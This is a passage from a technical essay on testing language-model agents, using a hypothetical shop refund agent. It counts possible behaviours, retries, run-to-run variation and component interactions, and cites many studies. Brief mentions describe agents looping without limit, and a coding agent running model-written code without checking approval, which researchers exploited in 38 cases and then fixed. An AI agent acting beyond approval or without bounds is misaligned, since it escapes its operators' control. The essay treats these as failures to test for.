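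The shop's agent relies on a limit of this kind, a cap of three attempts, to keep the number of behaviours finite. Its planner may choose a rejected plan again, so three attempts allow 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 sequences of plans. Forbidding repeats would leave 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 and reduce the total number of behaviours by only 28%.

Some agents lack any effective cap. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling models or tools without limit. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects. One project kept calling its model for as long as the model requested web searches, and added every request to the context. Popular frameworks offer limits on the number of steps, but developers can omit them or place them outside the repeating loop. The search could find only loops visible in the code, so it would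 miss an agent that keeps working without progress for other reasons.

### Replanning and reflection follow the same multiplication

Language-model agents can recover from failure in several places. A ReAct loop can respond to a failed tool call, a planner can write a new plan, and a reviewer can send back a whole attempt. Ready-made code often handles part of this recovery. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) describes an add-on for Google's agent framework that retries a failed tool up to three times and guides the model in reflecting on the error.

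In each case the agent acts again after a failure, so the number of ways to fail multiplies the number of ways to continue. Moving the retry changes the count relatively little. If the shop's agent retried each subtask up to twice instead of retrying whole attempts, one subtask would have 1,365 + 1,365² + 1,365³ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁹ behaviours, and three subtasks with ten plans would have about 1.6 × 10²⁹. This is a hundredth of the present total, only because the planner chooses once instead of three times. Both designs allow up to 45 tool calls, which account for most of the count.

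The benefit of recovery appears in language-model agents too. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites and desktop applications. The agents recovered from 725 of them without outside help. They completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 20.6% where they recovered from none, and 18.0% where they recovered from only some, so a single unresolved error may be enough to make a run fail. Some of the gap between full recovery and none probably reflects easier tasks, which would make both recovery and completion more likely.

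### No fixed list of untried plans

A language model writes its plans during the run, so there is no j to put into the formulas. The nearest BDI systems are the programming languages 2APL and 3APL, whose rules can rewrite a failed plan into a different one. Winikoff and Cranefield left these languages out because the rules can be almost anything. A model that replans has even fewer restrictions. It is also unclear when one of its plans counts as new. "Find the order and refund it" and "look up the purchase, then return the money" are worded differently but could lead to the same tool calls.

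A failed call usually stays in the model's context, and *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that this record can make the model more likely to repeat the call. The study tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and compared how likely they were to write a failing call before and after the harness had recorded its failure. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, so the models were mainly copying text from their context. Telling them not to repeat the call did not help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition more frequent, because it restored the context that had led to the call.

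Gumaan also tried preventing the model from writing the exact text of a failed call again. This is close to the BDI rule against repeating a plan, but the rule suits language-model agents less well. Woo and colleagues distinguish errors that call for a corrected request, errors that no retry can fix, and temporary errors, such as a brief outage, after which the agent should make the same call again. They found that after temporary errors, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. A harness that blocked all repeats would make this worse, and one that always allowed them would need to limit their number.

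These were small or medium-sized open models, and stronger ones probably choose better. Reasoning models, for example, stayed accurate in the experiment that planted errors in their earlier answers. But the model still makes the choice, so a tester cannot exclude repeated calls from the count unless the harness forbids them.

### Failures the agent cannot see clearly

In the BDI formulas, an action either succeeds or fails and the agent knows which, but a tool call over a network can succeed and still return an error. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies such cases and adds a check before each retry. If the shop's refund tool times out after the payment system has sent the $40, a plain retry sends another $40. With the check, the agent would look for the refund first and retry only if it had not gone through.

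This uncertainty adds behaviours. The shop's two tools that change something, the refund and the message, have four outcomes each, because a call can take effect or not and can report success or an error. The two tools that only read data have two outcomes each. A tool call therefore has 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12 possibilities, instead of the eight in the earlier count with success and failure. One subtask now has 271,453 behaviours, about seven times as many as before.

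The start and end of recovery can be unclear as well. In 172 of the 725 recoveries that Duan and colleagues recorded, nothing in the run showed that the agent had noticed its error. In one example, an agent keeps switching between two product pages and then simply chooses the right product. A BDI agent starts recovery when an action reports failure, but an agent with reflection starts it when a reviewer rejects the work. A mistaken reviewer can trigger a second attempt by rejecting a correct refund, or prevent one by accepting a false promise.

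An agent can clearly succeed and still behave incorrectly. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a traffic controller that turns every light at a junction green. Its actions all work and it achieves its goal, so the formulas would count this run as a successful path even though the behaviour is wrong.

### Attempts that fail together

The fall from 72% to 0.81% depends on failures being independent. If the three plans for the main goal each failed 20% of the time but always failed together, the goal would fail in 20% of runs. This could easily happen in the shop, where an outage of the payment system would cause every plan that includes a refund to fail.

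Retries by language-model agents are far from independent. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) analyses results from Verdent, an agent that fixes bugs in real software projects. Verdent solved 76.1% of the tasks at the first attempt. If later attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, three attempts would have solved 1 − 0.239³ = 98.6%, but they solved 81.2%. Yang attributes the difference to contamination, in which a failed attempt stays in the context and misleads the next one. Yang's model fits the result if each later attempt succeeds only 11.3% of the time.

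That fit is weak evidence for contamination, because Yang chose the 11.3% to match a single result. Tasks also differ in difficulty, and those left after a first failure tend to be the hard ones. In Yang's own figures, the coding agent USEagent solved 49.5% of its tasks in five attempts, when independent attempts would be expected to solve 86.7%. It started each attempt afresh, so no failed attempt could mislead it. Difficulty could therefore explain much of Verdent's shortfall too. Clearing the context before a retry, as Yang recommends, would not make the hard tasks easier, and in Gumaan's small models it increased repetition.

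Recovery from one error can also be linked to recovery from later ones. Duan and colleagues found that after an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, but from only 47.5% of errors of other types. They suggest that the agent reuses what it learned. Alternatively, some types of error may be easy to recover from each time.

When failures are linked, recovery helps less, but the number of paths stays the same because the count includes every path the harness permits, however rarely the agent succeeds on it. Verdent's two extra attempts raised its success rate by 5.1 percentage points. The shop's two retries add the same number of behaviours whether they fix half of the failed requests or almost none.

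## How often the possible behaviours occur

Many of the shop agent's 1.6 × 10³¹ possible behaviours would almost never occur. If the agent nearly always followed the same few paths, a tester could run those and largely ignore the total. This works better the more concentrated the agent's choices are, and entropy measures that concentration.

### The effective number of paths

If the options at a step have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the step's entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and its effective number of options is exp(H). This is the number of equally likely options that would be just as hard to predict. It equals 5 when five options are equally likely, and 1 when one option is certain.

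The shop's executor has five options at each step, because it can call one of four tools or end the subtask. Suppose it takes its usual option 95% of the time and each of the other four 1.25% of the time. Then

H = −0.95 ln 0.95 − 4 × 0.0125 ln 0.0125 ≈ 0.2678,

and the step has exp(0.2678) ≈ 1.31 effective options. If the steps are independent, their entropies add up. A run of 20 such steps has 5²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10¹³ possible paths but only exp(20 × 0.2678) ≈ 212 effective ones.

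Running the 212 most common paths would not cover everything the agent does. The table sorts the 20-step runs by how often the agent chooses something other than its usual option.

| Unusual choices in the run | Number of paths | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 35.8% |
| One | 80 | 37.7% |
| Two | 3,040 | 18.9% |
| Three | 72,960 | 6.0% |
| Four or more | About 9.5 × 10¹³ | 1.6% |

The 212 most common paths account for about 74% of runs. A tester would need 3,121 paths to cover 92% of runs and about 76,000 to cover 98%.

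The effective number of paths also grows exponentially with the length of the run. Over 100 steps there are about 8 × 10⁶⁹ possible paths and 4 × 10¹¹ effective ones. Concentration makes the effective number a tiny fraction of the possible number, but it is still too many paths to run.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, applied the same measure to single tokens, estimating the effective number of next tokens in Llama models. Training a model to follow instructions and human preferences cut this number by a factor of two to five, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. At 1.2 per token, a 100-token thought has about 80 million effective wordings, compared with 10⁵⁰⁰ possible ones.

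The number usually fell further as the model wrote, because each token made the next ones more predictable. It rose again when Yang and colleagues inserted unexpected text. A harness inserts tool results throughout a run, so an agent may become less predictable than a model writing one long answer.

### Ten runs of the same question

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured how concentrated the behaviour of real agents is. A ReAct agent with three tools answered 200 questions, each requiring facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. It ran ten times per question with each of four models at temperature 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total. The runs averaged between 4.2 and 5.4 steps.

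| Model | Distinct action sequences per ten runs | Accuracy on questions with at most two sequences | Accuracy on questions with four or more | Questions consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% | 5.5% |

These agents were about as predictable as the one in the five-option example. In ten runs of five steps each, that agent would follow 3.2 distinct paths on average, which is within Mehta's range of 2.3 to 4.2.

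The agents were much more accurate on questions where their runs agreed, partly because hard questions lead to both disagreement and errors. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link weakened but remained for three of the four models. It disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered most of the questions correctly and consistently.

On the consistently wrong questions, an agent followed at most two sequences in ten runs and its most common answer was wrong. A tester cannot detect these errors by checking whether runs agree, and so needs an oracle that supplies the right answer. The oracle can also be wrong. On the hardest questions, about 30% of the answers marked consistently wrong were correct but worded differently from the answer key, such as "Kelly Osbourne" instead of "Kelly Lee Osbourne".

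Such errors also limit how much repeated runs can improve accuracy. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked better for three of the models. They were right on 87–88% of the questions they answered, but they answered only 54–62% of all questions. The same rule raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only about one point.

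As a check on longer tasks, Mehta ran the four models five times each on 50 bug-fixing tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench. Average length ranged from 10.5 steps for GPT-5 to 81.8 for Gemini 3 Pro. The models ranked in the same order of consistency, but their runs varied more in length, with a standard deviation of 18–69% of the mean number of steps, compared with 8–22% on the Wikipedia questions. Mehta did not report the number of distinct sequences for these tasks, but it was probably higher, since runs of different lengths cannot follow the same sequence.

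### Tool order is more stable than arguments

How much an agent's behaviour varies depends on the level at which it is described, as did the number of possible behaviours. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models at temperature 1, ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so none of the variation in the 1,140 runs came from the tools.

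Yagubyan compared the order of tools in two runs by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Dividing this count by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from 1 gives the similarity. For example, "order, policy, refund, message" and "order, refund, message" differ by one deletion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The average similarity was 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments. Each model produced only 1.6 to 3.3 distinct tool sequences per ten runs, but the final answers had identical text less than 5% of the time.

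Part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69 comes from how Yagubyan measured arguments. If one run makes an extra call, the later steps of the two runs no longer line up, and the arguments score zero wherever the tools at the same position differ. The gap therefore overstates how much the arguments vary when the agent calls the same tools.

The half of the model and task combinations with the more consistent tool order were correct in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% for the other half. Consistency of arguments had no detectable relation to success, and Yagubyan concluded that varied arguments are harmless. That is plausible for the wording of a search query, but it does not apply to the shop, where refunds of $40 and $400 differ only in an argument.

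When two runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time. However, the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls, so most steps in the experiment were among the first two. Longer runs give better evidence of early divergence. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recorded 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that two runs of the same task typically differed within the first 1% of their text. For one model at temperature 1, the median first difference was at the fifth token. Many of these differences only change the wording, but every later token then depends on a different context.

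Mehta and Yagubyan each used short tasks and models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models may choose more predictably at each step, but they also take on much longer tasks, which have more steps where their behaviour can vary.

### Counting whole sequences can mislead

Mehta counted distinct sequences. Ma and colleagues object to this approach because a single extra action makes two otherwise identical runs count as different. Yagubyan compared arguments across runs position by position, which has a related problem. After an extra action, the fourth step of one run may be taken in the same situation as the fifth step of the other. Ma and colleagues' method avoids both problems by merging equivalent states.

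In the household example, the agreement between runs was 0.44 at the starting state, 0.80 at the first countertop and 1 from the second countertop onwards. The merged graph shows where the runs differed and that the difference had no effect on the rest of the run, whereas a count of sequences would show only that they differed.

A count of sequences predicts success better in the household game than on AppWorld, where agents call the functions of simulated apps. The count scored between 0.66 and 0.87 in the household game (0.5 is chance) and between 0.48 and 0.53 on AppWorld, while the merged graph scored between 0.75 and 0.88 on AppWorld. One possible reason for the count's low scores there is that nearly every run followed its own sequence, which would put the count close to ten for easy and hard tasks alike. Run length alone cannot explain the difference, because runs averaged 22 to 33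 steps in the household game and 16 to 28 on AppWorld.

A high count of sequences therefore does not prove that an agent behaves unpredictably. Agreement between runs does not guarantee success either. Ma and colleagues found some tasks in a shopping benchmark where the runs were highly consistent but all failed.

### Why temperature zero does not make runs identical

A tester could try to remove the variation by lowering the temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a support agent that can look up an order, escalate the case, ask a question or deny the request. At temperature 1, the agent has a 64% probability of choosing the lookup, and the effective number of options is 2.6. At temperature 0.5, that probability rises to 87% and the effective number falls to 1.6. At temperature 0, only the lookup should remain.

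Runs at temperature 0 can still differ. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B ten times on the same 500 bug-fixing tasks at temperature 0, and it solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of them per run. The runs diverged later than at higher temperatures, but the share of tasks solved varied at least as much. Mehta tested 20 questions at temperature 0, with five runs each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed a single sequence per question, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 different sequences per question and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3.

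The variation begins with rounding. A computer that kept only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added 4 + 4 first and then 1,000, it would get 1,008, which it would round to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model's scores come from very long sums, so the order of addition can still change their last digits.

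On a server, that order can depend on other people's requests. Horace He identified this as the main cause of nondeterminism in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (*Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, September 2025). A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects how it splits up the sums. The batch size changes with the number of users, so the same request can receive slightly different scores at different times. This variation involves no random draw. Willison (2025) quotes He's observation that servers without graphics processors have the same problem.

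A change in the last digits of a token's score matters only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this can reverse which token ranks first. At temperatures above zero, these small changes shift the tokens' probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the shift was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

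One reversal can change the rest of the run. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature 0 in which an agent had to change the Paginator class in the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical. In one run, the agent then wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class", searched one file and later put the new code in the wrong place. In the other, it wrote "Let me check the Django source code", searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

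Engineers can prevent this by making the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines used this method to run the small model Qwen3-8B deterministically. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version, which slowed the model by about 34%, whereas the original slowed it by 61.5%. *Batch Invariance* documents a similar option in vLLM, another widely used server program, which is still non-deterministic by default. A company that rents a model through an online service usually cannot choose how the service computes. Hydari and Iqbal point out that even on a company's own server, a run can change because a database, a web page or the time of day has changed.

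Testing an agent at temperature 0 can also be a poor guide to how it will perform at a higher temperature. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' harnesses, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. For another model, Devstral-2, temperature made no significant difference.

### A deterministic agent still meets many inputs

If the shop made its agent fully deterministic and froze all its data, each input would lead to exactly one path, and one test would show what the agent does with that input. The shop still couldn't test every input, because customers write different messages about different orders, and there are far too many sensible messages to try them all.

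Ordinary deterministic programs also have too many inputs to test, but testers can see in the code that every refund below $100 takes the same branch, so they need to test only a few amounts. Nothing in an agent's code guarantees that two messages with the same meaning lead to the same path. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several studies in which changes to spacing, punctuation or capital letters caused large shifts in a model's performance. A deterministic agent's behaviour can therefore vary with a customer's choice of words, much as an ordinary agent's behaviour varies with random draws.

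Repeated runs of one task may also be a poor guide to how an agent behaves on others. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, analysed 9,191 runs of six coding agents. They trained a model to predict success from features such as the number of steps and the share of edits, then compared runs by which features drove the prediction. For an agent built on the largest Llama model, the average similarity was 0.35 between runs of the same task and 0.07 across all its runs. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both averages were about 0.8.

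This evidence is limited because the large gap between the two agents appeared only with that measure and largely vanished when Banerjee and Raichura compared the features directly. All the Llama agents also used the same harness, which may explain some of their behaviour. Still, a tester who runs one request ten times has no reason to assume that a different request would give equally consistent results.

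### Whether concentration makes the large count harmless

For short, fixed tasks, it is reasonable to object that the 10³¹ paths do not matter if nearly all of them never occur. Mehta's agents followed only a few sequences per question, and a tester who ran each question ten times would have seen most of what they usually did.

The objection weakens as runs get longer. The table shows the effective number of paths for a step with five options when the agent takes its usual option 95%, 99% or 99.9% of the time.

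| Steps in the run | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 212 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4 × 10¹¹ | 1,100 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 10⁵⁸ | 10¹⁵ | 104 |

Very predictable agents could therefore keep the number of effective paths small even on long tasks. An agent with 500 steps at 99.9% has fewer effective paths than one with 20 steps at 95%. But if an agent's tasks become five times longer, its unusual choices must become more than five times rarer to keep the number from growing.

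Long tasks already show large differences between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) ran agents three times on long tasks in business software. On a task that involved processing expense claims, versions of Opus and Qwen reached the same best score of 0.80, but Qwen did not reach it reliably. *SaaS-Bench* attributes the variation to path dependence, in which early steps affect what the agent can do later. A third model, Doubao, scored 0.10 in all three runs.

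Varied inputs weaken the objection further, because the effective numbers in the table are for one request and a shop receives thousands of different ones. Some requests will share paths, but the tester cannot know how many without running them.

An agent that handles many requests will also follow some of its rare paths. If the shop's agent made 20 choices per run, took the usual option 95% of the time, and handled a million identical requests, it would follow about 60,000 different paths, although the effective number of paths is only 212. About 75,000 of the runs would contain three or more unusual choices. These figures hold if the steps are independent. The true number of unusual runs could be higher if one error makes later errors more likely.

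Most of these rare paths may be harmless, such as one that checks the refund policy an extra time. A few may be harmful, and ordinary testing would probably miss them. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 tests, yet the shop would see it about 100 times in a million requests. The shop can probably tolerate a clumsy message, but it needs to find a failure that refunds the wrong customer before the agent goes live, or have the harness block it.

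## When tests of the parts carry over to the whole

Because the number of behaviours grows by multiplication, checking each component separately would take far fewer tests than checking the whole agent. The shop's ten plans have three subtasks each, so there are at most 30 different subtasks, each with 1,365 possible tool sequences. Checking every plan once and every sequence in every subtask once takes 10 + 30 × 1,365 = 40,960 cases, while a single attempt by the whole agent has 2.5 × 10¹⁰ possible behaviours.

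The smaller number is enough only if each component behaves as tested on the inputs it gets from the other components. Suppose the executor completes 98% of clearly worded subtasks and 60% of vague ones, and the tester writes only clear ones. If the planner words a fifth of its subtasks vaguely, the executor completes 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 60% = 90.4% of them. Its failure rate is then 9.6%, almost five times the 2% measured in the test, although neither component has changed. The planner may also pass its test if that test checks only whether the plan lists the right subtasks.

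*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) states the general problem for companies that run several agents: "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Two of the six kinds of failure it describes could easily occur in the shop. Agents that use similar models can fail on the same inputs, and an agent can adopt another's error instead of checking it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners, and found that gains measured in one layer of a system often don't improve the final result.

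### Measuring an interaction effect

An interaction effect is the part of two components' combined effect that their separate effects do not account for. Measuring it requires results with neither component, with each one alone and with both. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison on 400 theorems from mathematics textbooks. An agent based on GPT-5.2 had to translate each theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agent had a search tool for looking up Lean's definitions, feedback from the Lean compiler, both or neither. The table gives the share of translations that compiled and kept the theorem's meaning.

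| | No compiler feedback | Compiler feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 19.75% | 61.25% |
| Search | 33.00% | 62.00% |

Search alone added 13.25 percentage points and feedback alone added 41.5. If these effects added up, the agent with both would have reached 19.75 + 13.25 + 41.5 = 74.5%. It reached 62%, so the interaction effect was −12.5 points. The two tools partly do the same job, since the compiler also reports names that do not exist. Search added only 0.75 points to an agent that already had feedback, far less than a test of search without feedback would have led a tester to expect.

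The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. Search alone cut the failure rate by about a sixth, from 80.25% to 67%. If it had also removed a sixth of the failures that remained with compiler feedback, the agent's success rate would have been 67.6%. The actual rate was 5.6 points below that prediction, compared with 12.5 points below the prediction from adding the two separate gains. Because success rates cannot exceed 100%, two helpful components will often raise the rate by less than the sum of their separate gains, even if neither affects how the other works.

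### All 32 combinations of five components

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection together, with each component either on or off, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Each component was a block of text in the model's instructions. The planning block instructed the model to work out before each action what information it still needed, and the reflection block instructed it to check after each result whether it was closer to an answer. Both blocks were simpler than the shop's planner and reviewer because those run as separate steps.

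The agents could take at most four steps per question. One task was 100 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. Liu scored the answers by F1, which measures how much their words overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other task was 100 school mathematics problems, scored by the share answered correctly. Most of the experiments used the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Liu also ran all 32 combinations on Llama 3.1 70B with the Wikipedia questions, and some of them on two small Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5.

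| Components | Wikipedia, 8B, one run | Wikipedia, 8B, mean of ten runs | Wikipedia, 70B, one run | Mathematics, 8B, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.284 | 0.233 | 0.369 | 0.22 |
| Tool use, reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 | 0.441 | 0.33 |
| Tool use, structured reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 | 0.441 | 0.43 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 | 0.372 | 0.24 |

On the Wikipedia questions, the 8B model did best with tools alone and worst with planning and memory but no tools, which scored 0.000. The 70B model did best with tools and reflection, and worst with memory and structured reasoning, which scored 0.043. On mathematics, the 8B model did best with tools, structured reasoning and reflection.

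All five components together did not clearly beat the best smaller set in any setting. The evidence that they did worse is strongest for the 8B model on the Wikipedia questions, where tools alone scored higher in eight of ten runs (p = 0.023). The gap for the 70B model comes from one run and could be chance (p = 0.13). Claude Haiku 4.5 scored almost the same with tools alone (0.396) as with all five components (0.398). Stronger models may therefore lose less from unnecessary components, at least on short questions.

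The largest interaction that Liu reports is between structured reasoning and reflection. In the first run of the 8B model, adding structured reasoning to tools lowered the score by 0.067, and adding reflection instead lowered it by 0.072. If these effects simply added up, using both would have lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.145. The actual score was 0.271, an interaction of +0.126. Without tools, the same pair had an interaction of −0.048. The pair's interaction therefore depended on whether tools were present, which tests of every pair in isolation would have missed.

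However, one run exaggerated the effect. With averages over ten runs, the predicted score is 0.233 − 0.018 − 0.040 = 0.175 and the actual score is 0.220, so the interaction falls to +0.045. Liu treats the three-way effect as exploratory, and it was close to zero on mathematics.

Liu also concludes that developers can assess components independently. The evidence is that a formula that gives each component a fixed effect and ignores interactions explained 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores, and adding an interaction for every pair made its predictions worse. Liu's conclusion is too strong, because tool use alone explains about 86% of the variation in those scores. Among combinations with the same tool-use setting, the fixed effects of the other four components explain only about 40% of the differences. The rest comes from some mixture of interactions and chance. The comparison also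 favours tool use, because the command for submitting an answer was in the tool-use block, so agents without tools lacked it.

One figure per component can mislead, because the same component harms some answers and not others. Liu looked at 19 questions that the agent answered well with tools alone and badly with all five components. On 13 of them, adding at least one of the extra components did no harm, while adding another spoiled the answer. Planning harmed the answer on 84% of the 19 questions, memory and reflection on 68% each, and structured reasoning on 58%. When Liu reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, tools alone still beat all five components, but the ranking of the combinations changed considerably. A developer who edits a prompt may therefore have to measure the interactions again.

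### Standard interfaces did not remove the interactions

Separate modules might interact less than Liu's components, which shared one prompt. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) built agents from separate modules for perception, memory, reasoning, reflection and action. Each module receives and returns data of a fixed type, so an experimenter can replace one without rewriting the others. In their main test, the agent works as a courier in a simulated city and is scored on its hourly profit in dollars, averaged over three runs.

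The table compares a simple memory, which keeps the most recent steps, with MemoryBank, which also keeps summaries and general lessons. The agent reasons either with ReAct or with chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before choosing an action.

| Model | Reasoning | Simple memory | MemoryBank | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | ReAct | 12.64 | 7.49 | −5.15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Chain-of-thought | 12.62 | 19.48 | +6.86 |
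| Qwen3.5-27B | ReAct | 18.57 | 34.70 | +16.13 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Chain-of-thought | 25.62 | 41.71 | +16.09 |

With the 9B model, a test of MemoryBank under chain-of-thought would have predicted a gain for the ReAct agent, which instead lost $5.15 an hour. The interaction effect is about $12 with the 9B model and four cents with the 27B model. Each average covers only three runs, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that chance may affect individual results. But the interfaces were the same in all eight cases, so a fixed data type evidently did not guarantee that a module would have the same effect in all of them.

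One of their recorded runs suggests a reason. The agent first wrote a plan and then followed it, using a memory that returned earlier steps in full, including repeated copies of the instructions and the map. With four minutes to deliver an order, it calculated that the ride to the restaurant would take 3.7 minutes and set off, overlooking the further 3.9 minutes it needed to reach the customer. In another run, with a memory of short summaries, the agent worked out that it could recharge its scooter and still deliver on time. The two runs involved different orders, so they illustrate the explanation but don't prove it. However, agents that planned first averaged $17.43 an hour with the summaries and $6.18 with the full steps.

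Training can create the same dependence. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 4B model on the courier task without summaries of its history. Replacing the simple memory with MemoryBank then reduced the ReAct agent's profit from $5.62 to $4.03. When they trained the model with regular summaries of its history, the same replacement increased profit from $5.83 to $7.07. The first model had learned to work with a different kind of input from the kind MemoryBank supplied.

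### A reflection that overrode known facts

*When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (Li and Tao, 2026) traces an interaction to a single tool call. An agent based on Claude Haiku 3.5 had five attempts at each of 51 questions about a database. Between attempts, a stronger model could write a reflection on what had gone wrong, extract facts about the database, or do both. The next attempt started with this text in its context.

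In one task, the agent had to find the notes on a match that ended by decision. With stored facts, the agent knew in later attempts that the table "Tournament Results" had a column of notes, so it skipped the call that lists all tables and finished in three or four steps. With reflection alone, the context contained a corrected plan whose first step was to list all tables, and the agent did so every time. With both, the agent had the table's name but also a plan to look for the table, and it listed the tables in four of five attempts.

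Across all 51 questions, agents with stored facts skipped the unnecessary call in 77% of later attempts, but agents that also had reflections skipped it in only 20%. Success within five attempts was 58.8% with reflection alone and 52.9% with reflection and facts. Li and Tao suggest that an explicit list of steps overrides facts that only imply a shortcut. Each type of memory worked as intended, since the facts were correct and the plan led to a right answer.

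The drop in success, from 30 correct answers to 27, is weak evidence by itself, and Li and Tao report no significance test for it. On a second set of 49 questions, success fell by one question, from 49.0% to 46.9%. The agent's steps changed much more, including on the second set, where the share of skipped calls fell from 70% to 23%.

The experiments by Zhang, Liu, Chen and their colleagues measure success, which is only indirect evidence about the number of behaviours. If two components produce thousands of new tool sequences that all succeed, the interaction effect on success is zero. A large effect can also arise without any new sequence, if the agent chooses a bad existing one more often. The experiments do show that a component's test results can depend on the other components present, so a tester needs some reason to believe that those results will carry over.

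### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Assume-guarantee reasoning supplies such a reason. It gives each component a contract that states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives an example similar to the shop. The agent assumes that a policy service supplies valid information about refund limits, and guarantees to issue refunds only within those limits.

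For the whole shop, the contracts could form a chain:

1. For any request, the planner returns subtasks that each name one of the customer's orders and a permitted action.
2. Given such a subtask, the executor returns a true record of what it did.
3. Given a true record, the reviewer accepts the attempt only if the refund follows the policy.

If all three hold, every accepted attempt follows the policy. The tester can check each contract separately, because each guarantee provides what the next component assumes. The components can still depend on each other in some ways. For example, the executor may word its record differently after each plan, as long as the record is true.

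Retries complicate this chain because the planner also receives the reviewer's criticism. The tester can avoid a circular argument by taking the attempts in order. The first attempt involves no criticism, so its contracts depend only on the customer's request. The contracts for the second attempt can then rely on those for the first, and the contracts for the third on those for the first two.

*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to ordinary code. Language models propose a contract for each function, and a conventional program checks whether the function satisfies it. This found confirmed bugs in real device drivers too large to check in one piece.

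A component that contains a language model sometimes fails to meet its guarantee. Suppose the planner fails in 1% of attempts, the executor in 1% of subtasks and the reviewer in 1% of attempts. In an attempt with three subtasks, the chance of at least one failure is at most 1% + 3 × 1% + 1% = 5%, even if failures tend to occur together. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that safe deployment of language-model agents requires contracts that include such probabilities.

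The 5% is valid only if the executor's 1% holds for the subtasks that this planner writes. A tester can meet this condition by taking the executor's test cases from the planner's recorded output, but must collect new cases whenever the planner changes.

Developers rarely enforce complete contracts. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a language model. For each place, one AI agent worked out what the program should require without seeing the code, another extracted what the code did require, and human reviewers checked the results. In 82% of the places, the program checked something both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every requirement. For example, the coding agent CodeWhale checked that a model's reply contained code, then ran that code without checking that anyone had approved it.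 What a program should require is partly a matter of judgement, but many of the gaps were real weaknesses. The researchers examined 60 ways to exploit them, made 38 work, and stopped all 38 by enforcing the missing requirement in code.

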